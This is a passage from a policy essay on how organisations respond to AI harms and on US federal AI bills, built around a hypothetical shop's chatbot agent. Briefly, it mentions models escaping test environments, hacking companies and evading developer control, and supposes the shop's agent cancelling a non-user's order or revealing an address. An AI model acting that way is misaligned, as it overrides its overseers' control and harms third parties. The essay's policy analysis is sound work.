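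Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of incidents with responses. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. This implies that roughly 4% of incidents in the first group had a response, compared with about 15% in the second. But the responses in the second group came from parents, celebrities and politicians, and none came from anyone responsible, so the comparison measures how strongly people demanded an answer.

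Richards and colleagues found several incidents involving businesses that, like the shop, use a language model from a large technology company. They found no response from the companies that had built the models, which is the worst pattern for the shop. When companies did respond to incidents involving more than one party, they often blamed somebody else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running articles by invented AI authors, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a hospital system that predicted sepsis poorly pointed out that its customers could adjust it. A developer in the anti-trafficking study argued similarly, before any harm had happened, that the ethics of a tool are up to whoever applies it.

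These patterns are suggestive, but the numbers are not reliable estimates of how often companies respond. The database draws on English-language news and on what a few active contributors submit. A shop that quietly refunded a customer would not be recorded as having responded. The contrast between users and organisations depends heavily on Microsoft's behaviour in two incidents, which also differed in other ways.

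Profit also can't explain every gap. Governments don't use facial recognition in arrests to make a profit, yet Richards and colleagues found very few responses when public bodies caused the harm. The charities in the anti-trafficking study had no shareholders either. Defenders of the profit explanation can reply that other organisations have incentives too. An adviser to charities told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor", not the person it is meant to help. That is a good reply, but it extends the claim from firms to anyone who depends on somebody other than the victim. Outside enforcement would then have to cover police forces and charities as well.

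Another weakness of enforcement is that people can fear a penalty without knowing what to look for. The shop could be terrified of lawsuits and still never think of the couriers its agent blames for late parcels. Supporters of liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, would answer that it gives the shop a reason to find out. Legislators don't have to foresee the harm, because the shop pays whether or not a rule covers couriers. This argument is fairly convincing for harms that victims notice and can prove, but much weaker when customers get a slightly worse answer and give up.

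### Matching the remedy to the gap

The shop has gaps of all three kinds. Every company faces the same question about whether a chatbot must disclose that it is software, and a specific rule in the AI Act now answers it. The apology was different because the answer depended on how customers understood particular replies, which the team could not have learned from a longer policy.

The worse answers are mainly a problem of incentives, since the team already knows about the harm. Consultation could improve the fix but wouldn't fund it. The director could set a binding limit herself, but she could also drop it when sales fall. A limit set from outside the company would be harder to drop.

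A team can often tell which remedy it needs by asking what would happen if it had the answer. If it would simply follow the answer, and other companies need the same one, it should ask for a rule. If the answer would depend on who uses the product, the team needs to spend time with those people. If the team already has the answer and still isn't acting on it, more guidance won't help.

Many gaps need both law and the judgment of people who know the product. A law could require companies to consult the people a product affects and to act on serious findings, with a regulator checking that they did. Product teams would still work out the details, but they could no longer ignore the problem. This seems the most promising approach for harms like the shop's, though no study has compared it with the alternatives.

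### What the US proposals would cover

The US Congress is considering much stronger outside enforcement, but mostly for a different set of harms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals made by 4 December 2026. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

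| Proposal | Main features | Would it reach the shop's worse answers? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties | Probably not; liability might cover some other harms by the shop's agent |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Probably not |
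| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Probably not |

Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argued for enforcement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said. Her argument could apply to the shop too, but her examples were models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and the bill's requirements are for frontier models, the most capable ones.

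The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act shows this focus especially clearly. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill would apply only to a "handful of companies". The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), mentioned risks such as murder, extortion and a model evading its developer's control. It excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. That exclusion would probably have applied if the shop's agent had revealed an address because of a fault in the order system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined the new version.

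Other federal measures are similar. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

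It makes sense to start with frontier models because one that can attack other companies' computers could do far more damage than a rude chatbot, and consumer, privacy and equality laws already cover some ordinary harms. Shops that build on these models may also benefit if the developer has to test them more thoroughly. But an evaluation of the model won't show what happens after a shop connects it to customer orders, or whether people with dyslexia can get a refund.

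The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to closing that gap. If the agent cancels an order belonging to someone who isn't using the chat, and nobody intended it, that person appears to be a third party who could claim against the model's developer. If the shop had chosen the agent's tools and permissions, the claim's success would depend on the rule's final wording. A customer who received a bad answer would have a weaker case, because the agent took no action against anyone outside the conversation.

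At least one federal bill does address an ordinary product. In June, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to have design guardrails and parental settings. They were responding to concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill resembles the specific rules practitioners ask for, but it covers only one group of users and a limited set of harms.

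None of the three major proposals is law, and progress in the House has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached a full House vote. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

For now, American rules on everyday AI products come largely from the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* mentions a New York law on AI in advertising and California laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography. The three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so states could keep adding to them. A shop in a state that hasn't acted would still have its older legal duties, but its director would still decide how much answers may differ between customers or, if she set no limit, the engineer would.
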